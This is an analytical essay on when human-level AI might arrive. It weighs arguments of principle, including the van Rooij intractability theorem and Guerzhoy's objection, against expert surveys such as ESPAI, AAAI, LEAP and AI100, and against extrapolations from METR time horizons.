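Toby Walsh argued against inevitability long before the AGI announcements of September 2026. In an excerpt that Scroll.in published from his 2018 book *2062*, he estimated that computers would need at least half a century to match people, and possibly more than a century, because the necessary breakthroughs are hard to predict. His detailed objections are to the singularity, the point at which a machine could repeatedly redesign itself and leave people far behind.

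Walsh argues that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. A dog with a faster brain would still be unable to play chess. He also sees no logical reason why a machine smarter than people must be able to build one smarter than itself. He distinguishes doing a task well from getting better at learning. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people, but that did not make it a faster learner.

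Chalmers had already conceded that self-improvement might peter out. If one generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the next might gain only 5% and the one after that 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, the machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original makers.

None of this counts much against human-level AI, which could arrive without any such explosion. The point about learning is also much weaker now that the best models need less practice at the ARC-AGI-3 games than most people do.

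Self-improvement could still affect how soon human-level AI arrives, if it begins before machines reach that level. Walsh thinks this is unlikely because, if a machine less intelligent than people could start the process, people could probably have built one already. But people may be unable to build a machine even if it is less intelligent than they are. In 2018, for example, nobody knew how to make one that could do even mediocre AI research. Chalmers allows that a system far below human level overall could start the process if it were good enough at designing other systems. AI agents that write code for new models might be an early example, though people still direct much of that work.

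Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made a more general case in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction is working out what follows from given premises, and induction is generalising from examples. Abduction is guessing at an explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and supposes it has rained, although a burst pipe would also explain it. Larson argues that everyday thought and scientific discovery both depend on abduction, while machine learning is only induction on a large scale. Nobody knows how to program abduction or to get it by combining the other two. Larson calls it a myth that researchers are already on a path that must end in human-level AI, but he leaves open whether anyone will find such a path.

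A defender of present methods can reply that brains make these guesses, so some physical process can produce them, and that a network can learn a procedure nobody knows how to write down. Success at ARC-AGI-3 also requires something close to abduction, because players have to guess the hidden rules. Larson could answer that a small game allows only a few explanations, while a doctor may meet a patient whose illness fits nothing on the usual list. His objection to inevitability holds in either case, because nobody can be certain of reaching human-level AI soon by a method they haven't found, although not knowing the method is no evidence that finding it will take a long time.

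### A theorem about learning human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues go further and offer a mathematical proof. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle, but they argue that nobody could create such a machine by training it on human data in any realistic amount of time.

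Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, and intractable if no method does. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs one million, which a laptop can do in an instant. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is out of reach for any computer.

The possible ways to behave multiply even faster. Take a receptionist who decides only whether to let each visitor in, on the basis of yes-or-no facts such as whether the visitor has a badge, has an appointment or is carrying a parcel. Three facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of visitor. The receptionist could admit or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸, or 256, complete ways to do the job:

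| Yes-or-no facts | Possible situations | Possible ways to behave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | A number with 315,653 digits |

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She then has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies this condition:

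Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation drawn from D and written as a string of *n* binary digits.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random choice would be human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

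This is a very low standard. Suppose that in each situation people might do either of two things out of eight, so guessing is right 25% of the time. With *n* at 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², a program that is right 25.01% of the time passes. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

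To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Given samples that each consist of a string of binary digits and one extra digit, the task is to decide whether some short, fast program predicts the extra digit every time or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Telling them apart could be hard for the same reason that a cipher is hard to break. Encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key, even though a short program containing the key could decrypt it.

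The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give this method the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and the extra digit as the behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise nothing could have beaten chance. If it does not, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found something better than chance.

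The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible, so no such method exists. Like most results of this kind, the theorem depends on an unproved assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept. The assumption is roughly that P ≠ NP, meaning computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims of inevitability are false. They argue that engineers are bound to succeed only if they have a method that finds human-level AI in a realistic time, and the theorem rules this out. They call any system that companies could build in the next few decades a "decoy", which may look human in casual tests but will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities, such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind in pieces would not avoid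 the problem, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap in van Rooij and colleagues' proof. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the letter D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the learning problem, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which could be almost anything.

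A learning method might work very well on human behaviour and fail completely on ciphers. The last step of the proof would then be invalid, because the method's failure to beat chance would not show that no perfect program exists. The proof holds if the method has to learn from any data, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

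Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would imply that image recognition is intractable, though neural networks have done it well since 2012. Every step still works if "human-like AI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet".

The receptionist's job shows how much a learner can gain from structure in the data. With 20 facts about each visitor, a learner who assumes nothing about the rule would have to see all 1,048,576 kinds of visitor, because it can't infer the decision about one kind from the decisions about others. If the learner instead assumes that a single fact decides the matter, only 40 rules are possible, since each of the 20 facts could count either for or against a visitor. If the facts vary independently and at random, each new visitor rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules, and ten visitors are usually enough.

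An assumption like this is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to try some patterns before others. It helps only if it suits the data. Human behaviour has plenty of structure to exploit. For instance, chess players make only legal moves, and most avoid giving away their queen. Some kinds of neural network seem to learn well from photographs because their design suits the structure of images. Nobody has proved whether a bias good enough for human-level AI exists.

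Defenders of the theorem could cite van Rooij and colleagues' claim that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Human behaviour would then include ciphers and every other hard case. Guerzhoy anticipates this reply and doubts that people carry out arbitrary procedures in practice. People mostly follow procedures that somebody has already described, and a model can learn from the description. They also write down intermediate steps, which may make a procedure much easier to learn.

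A secret key makes a person's encrypted messages unpredictable, but no employer would expect a new colleague to guess the key. An AI system that can encrypt a message when given the key can do what the person does. Guerzhoy leaves open whether the proof can be repaired. Anyone repairing it would have to give a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and show that the parts nobody can learn matter.

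Even a repaired proof might not rule out HLMI, because the theorem is about imitating people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster could still fail a test of human-likeness, because it often chooses moves that no grandmaster would. Dr. Ingenia also can learn only from examples of what people do, whereas a model that practises mathematics with a proof checker finds out whether its own attempts work.

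### Worst cases and ordinary cases

When computer scientists prove a problem intractable, they usually mean that no fast method solves every case. Many cases may still be easy. Sudoku with no limit on grid size is intractable if P ≠ NP, but a simple program like the one Wollowski's students write can solve newspaper puzzles. Puzzle makers want people to finish their puzzles, so they rarely publish the worst cases.

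Similarly, the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, even though nobody has shown that it does.

Limits from complexity theory also apply to people. If a problem would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, people can't solve it either, and human-level AI needs to do only what people can do. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a machine might not need to solve much harder problems to have a large effect, because a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionately large returns.

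In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses evolution to argue against claims of intractability. The Earth is a physical system that produced people who can talk, so if producing such beings is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Defenders of intractability can reply with Shulman and Bostrom's objection that only a planet where the unlikely event happened would have observers. Evolution did not learn by copying examples of human behaviour, so its success does not contradict the theorem. It does count against van Rooij and colleagues' broader claim that the creation of minds cannot be automated.

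### What arguments of principle can settle

The brain is good evidence that human-level AI is possible. But it arose through a process that no AI company is using, so it cannot show whether or when training language models will produce human-level AI.

Proofs of intractability do not establish when human-level AI could arrive either. They describe how the work grows as problems get larger without limit, while a forecast concerns problems of a particular size. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps is impractical when *n* is 300, but when *n* is 30 it needs about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Showing that human-level AI cannot arrive by 2036 would require comparing the work needed with the computing power companies will have by then. That comparison depends on estimates that no theorem provides, including how large the relevant problems are and how much structure they have.

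Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that something can be possible even if nobody is able to build it, and that point doesn't depend on the theorem. Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

Guerzhoy found that many well-known arguments against language models, including LeCun's argument about world models, come down to a claim about learning. A large enough network could represent a world model, so the dispute is over whether a system can learn one from a feasible amount of text. Researchers can investigate that by training and testing systems. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone builds a system with a human-level command of language, they will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

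## What surveys and panels of AI researchers say

Arguments of principle don't give a date for human-level AI, so people often ask AI researchers when they expect it. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The 2023 edition produced the dates 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Both dates depend heavily on how AI Impacts worded its questions and combined the answers.

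### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts chooses its experts by where they have published, not by reputation. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They emailed everyone whose address they could find and offered each person $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys asked almost the same questions but invited authors from only two of the conferences.

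To keep the survey short, a program gives each respondent a random selection of questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Questions about dates come in two forms, and each respondent sees only one form throughout:

- In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.
- In the fixed-years form, they give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL the longest period is 50 years.

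Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Suppose a researcher in October 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To estimate what this researcher would say about other years, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers control it, a shape and a scale. For any candidate curve, a program measures the gap between the curve and each answer, squares the three gaps and adds them up. It looks for the curve with the smallest total. A shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 years come close to the best fit:

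| Years after the survey | The researcher's answer | The fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 51.1% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.1% |

The curve also gives a 25% chance of HLMI within ten years, a figure the researcher never stated.

Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's curves, year by year. If five people's curves for some year are at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the combined forecast for that year is about 35%. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

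A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match all three of a respondent's answers exactly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found some very bad fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most fits were acceptable, though, and replacing the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly hardly changed the combined forecast.

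### The dates so far

The table gives the combined forecasts from the first three editions, as Grace and colleagues recalculated them:

| Year of the answers | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Age of the answers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 | 10 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 | 4 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 | 3 years |

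AI Impacts ran the fourth edition of ESPAI in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement gives no new dates for HLMI or FAOL, but "sooner" suggests that the forecasts moved earlier again, as they did in 2023. AI Impacts lists no later edition, so the survey has no responses from after AI systems began proving famous open conjectures.

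The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The longer invitation list does not seem to explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or winning a mathematics contest, that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 editions. On average, the 50% date moved one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Respondents expected AI to do most of these tasks within about a decade, so the dates had less room to move. But the contrast suggests that many people's general impression of AI changed without their revising their forecasts for individual abilities.

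In a 2012 and 2013 poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by sometime between 2040 and 2050. The poll used the easier definition, and many of its respondents had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI.

### Same event, different dates

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how someone puts a question rather than by what the question is about. ESPAI has two large ones. They are easiest to see in the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting, which Adamczewski published:

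| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who had to name a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while those who had to name a probability reached 50% only at 40 years. The invented researcher above gave the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions, and the curve fitted to those answers put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 25%. Respondents who were asked directly for the chance within ten years gave a median of 10%. Respondents got one of the two forms at random, so differences of opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, and AI Impacts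 gives them equal weight.

The gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is much larger. In all three editions, the forecast date for FAOL is more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. That order is impossible, because machines that can do every task can also do every job.

Grace and colleagues say respondents may have taken FAOL to require deployment, as Sarma and colleagues suggested, but they also list several other explanations. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about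 particular jobs may remind them of difficulties that "every task" does not bring to mind.

Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. In 2023, respondents asked which jobs were likely to be among the last automated most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and health care (56). Programming and mathematics have since been among the areas where AI has improved fastest.

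The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. In 2023 the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years, but a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. These forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, since people had not solved most of those problems either, but it is strange to expect machines to outdo people at everything before they solve one open problem. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem after only three years.

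Anyone can therefore quote 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on the case they want to make.

### A range in place of a date

People mostly quote the date for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Adamczewski recommends treating the two as versions of a single question, pooling the answers with equal weight and reporting a range. The pooled forecast also uses the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average. In the invented case of five people at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the median is 20%, because the two confident respondents no longer pull the result up. The choices make a large difference:

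| Answers used | 20% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, averaged | 2031 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, averaged | 2051 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2103 |

On this analysis, experts give a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or jobs by 2048, and an 80% chance that they will by 2103. This range reflects the typical respondent's uncertainty but not the disagreement among respondents, which Adamczewski reports separately. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave a chance near zero and another gave a chance near 100%, so a median between them is close to very few respondents' answers.

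The respondents did not seem to realise how widely their forecasts differed. Grace and colleagues asked them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and only 10% answered "a lot".

One fair objection is that pooling does not correct a framing effect. If only one of the questions, the one about tasks or the one about jobs, produces sensible answers, mixing the two sets makes the better answers worse. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the pooling, and very little confidence that the median is better than the average. But Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree by many years, so a critic of pooling would have to reject the date of 2047 too.

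The case for a range is strongest for forecasts about the next ten years. The averaged HLMI answers give a 20% chance by 2031, while the pooled answers give the same chance by 2048. Neither is close to a forecast that human-level AI is inevitable soon, and the median answer for the chance of HLMI within ten years was only 10%. However, in 2023 a substantial minority, at least 15% of the people who answered that question, put the chance at 50% or more.

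### The AAAI panel of March 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics, for its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. AAAI asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

This result concerns whether present methods are the right kind to produce AGI. It doesn't measure how soon researchers might find other methods, so it isn't a forecast that AGI is far away. A respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI in 2028 and one who expected no AGI before 2100 could both have answered "very unlikely".

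The meaning of the 76% result also depends on what each respondent counted as a current approach. Those who had larger pretraining runs in mind can support their doubts by noting that OpenAI's gains up to the end of 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Doubts about those methods as well are harder to defend, because in the 21 months since the report appeared, developers have used them to produce models that prove major theorems and learn unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people need. The 76% may still be right, because models remain weak at lasting memory and physical work, but many of them would probably answer differently if AAAI repeated the question today.

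In the same survey, 79% said that public perception of AI's abilities did not match reality. This could mean that the public overestimates AI or underestimates it. On most of the questions from the forecasting panel LEAP, the public expected slower progress than the experts did.

### LEAP's monthly questions

LEAP avoids some of ESPAI's problems. According to Murphy and colleagues, its panel includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, who answer new questions every month, so their forecasts do not take years to appear. Many of the same questions are also answered by superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, whereas most ESPAI respondents have no forecasting record that anyone could check.

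In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizons. At that point the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
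| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

All three groups expected the same rise over the following eight months, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, models would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert said 2030, so the experts apparently either expected progress to slow down soon or did not compare their two answers. The superforecasters expected less of a slowdown.

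Even if the experts are right about eight-hour software tasks, doing those tasks falls far short of HLMI, which also includes nursing and roofing. LEAP also asked about broad effects and major achievements, which are more closely related to human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". They also report that the experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at 30% or less.

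LEAP's first report misstated one of the panel's forecasts as a 23% chance that AI would follow a "rapid" scenario by 2030. Panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched events. After criticism from a forum user called titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in the report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

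The two figures can be far apart. A forecaster who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks everyone would recognise it, should answer 23%. A forecaster who sees only a 5% chance should also answer 23% if they expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it is true and 20% to choose it when it is false, because 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

### Three panels, five years apart

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, appoints a new panel every five years to write a joint report. Such a report gives reasons for its conclusions, which a survey rarely does, but it also plays down disagreements among the panel members.

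The 2016 panel, looking ahead to 2030, thought machines with their own long-term goals and intentions were unlikely in the near future. The 2021 panel, whose 17 members included Toby Walsh, addressed general AI directly in AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* It said machine-learning methods were "still far from producing fully general AI systems", but saw progress in learning from raw data without human labels, learning several tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and carrying skills over to new situations.

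The panel said that AI systems mainly lacked common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of the world, an understanding of causes and the ability to draw analogies. It described them as "very far from human abilities in all these areas" and added that they might never acquire common sense or general intelligence without a closer connection to the physical world.

The panel's technical judgement was good. It identified transformer-based language models as a promising tool for more general AI fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It did not foresee how much these models would gain from text alone. The panel also reported significant advances in continual learning, which is still among the weakest points of today's models. It gave no date, so nobody can score its answer as a forecast.

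Michael Wooldridge chaired the third panel, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). Its report came out in November 2026, and *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions. None includes a date or a probability for general AI. The panel credits the advances of the past five years chiefly to scaling. It says scaling is now running into limits on data and computing power, so developers are turning to reasoning and to more computation at the time of use.

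The panel also writes that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today, and it expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the present pace lasts. That is a considerable change of tone from the cautious answer of 2021. But the forecast is conditional, and the panel also describes investment on a scale that has raised fears of a financial bubble.

### Who answers

About 85% of the people ESPAI contacted did not take part, and the results would be misleading if their views differed from those of the people who did. Katja Grace's 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts gives three reasons to think the bias is small. A 15% response rate is normal or better for such a large mailing list. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong opinions about AI risk had little reason to be more eager than others to take part. About 95% of those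 who answered one question finished the survey.

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts could not tell from this whether busy or sceptical researchers with the same backgrounds would have answered differently, and Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions.

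Who is invited probably matters more. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff may know more because they work with models before release, but they also chose to join a company built on the expectation of powerful AI and have a stake in its success. The survey cannot separate these explanations, but a poll of company staff would give different results from a poll of AAAI's mostly academic group.

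*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers. Of these, 17 expected companies and governments to keep more and more of their best systems for coding and AI research to themselves. If they are right, most people who publish at conferences will be basing their forecasts on older systems, without access to the best ones. The 25 largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at developing AI without help, but they disagreed about what would happen after that.

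### Whether building AI helps in forecasting it

Researchers who train models know which methods are failing, which results are fragile and what their colleagues plan to try next. This helps them judge the next year or two, but forecasting when machines will do every job is a different skill. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual talent for it, and they cite earlier research in which experts forecast poorly in their own subjects.

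Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on researchers' HLMI forecasts. If experience in AI helped a great deal, senior and junior researchers might be expected to give different dates. The result doesn't prove that experience is useless, since everyone could be equally good at forecasting, but the size of the framing effects makes that hard to believe, because a person with a well-founded estimate should not double it when the question is worded differently.

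Averaging many people's guesses can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that most of them share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had forecast progress over the previous 18 months more accurately than superforecasters but had still underestimated it.

Grace defends the survey by arguing that governments and companies already act on guesses about AI, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She advises treating the figures as rough estimates.

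The timing of human-level AI also depends on things AI researchers do not study, such as how long investors will keep paying for larger data centres and whether governments will restrict training.

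## Extrapolating from measured progress

Forecasters who distrust surveys can extrapolate from how fast AI has improved. The measure most often used is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, but a time horizon has no upper limit, so the same trend can be extended from hour-long tasks to year-long ones.

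### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person completed it in two hours and another in eight, its length is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates.

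Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. A simple version is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- p is the chance that the agent succeeds.
- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h.
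- k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For an agent with a horizon of 27 hours, and with k set at 1 to keep the arithmetic easy, the curve gives:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 99% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 14% |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 1% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Nor does an agent have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

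### From 27 hours to a working year

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's latest results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a slower earlier trend, with a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024.

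The number of doublings needed to reach a longer task is the base-2 logarithm of the target length divided by 27 hours. Multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait, counted here from November 2026:

| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 to 10 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
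| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months (spring 2030) | 81 months (summer 2033) |

Every date in the table falls before the end of 2036. Someone who trusts the extrapolation can therefore argue that human-level AI is likely in the near term, almost regardless of which target counts as human level.

Errors in the human timings have a fairly small effect on the forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace, whereas changing the doubling time from 3.6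 to seven months delays the date when the horizon reaches a working year by 21 months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

The newest measurements are also noisy, because METR has few long tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR later warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the November update added longer tasks.

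Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that easy stretch by early 2025, so it cannot explain the speed of progress over the past year. Nobody has timed enough tasks that take people months to know whether there is another easy stretch, or an unusually hard one, among them.

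### Why neither date is a date for human-level AI

An agent with a 50% horizon of one working month would fail at half of month-long tasks. On the simple curve above, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take up to about 1.7 hours. For 99% reliability on month-long tasks, its 50% horizon would have to be about 612 times today's, counting from the 16 minutes in the table. That is 9.3 doublings, or 33 months at the current pace. METR does not report horizons for 99% success, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate. Requiring this reliability therefore delays the extrapolated date by a couple of years but does not change the argument.

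A larger problem is that the tasks differ from most real work. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows a project well may need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do an experienced employee's full day of work. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a test on it.

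METR compared progress across domains, including self-driving and ordinary computer use. It found similar exponential trends outside software but very different time horizons, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

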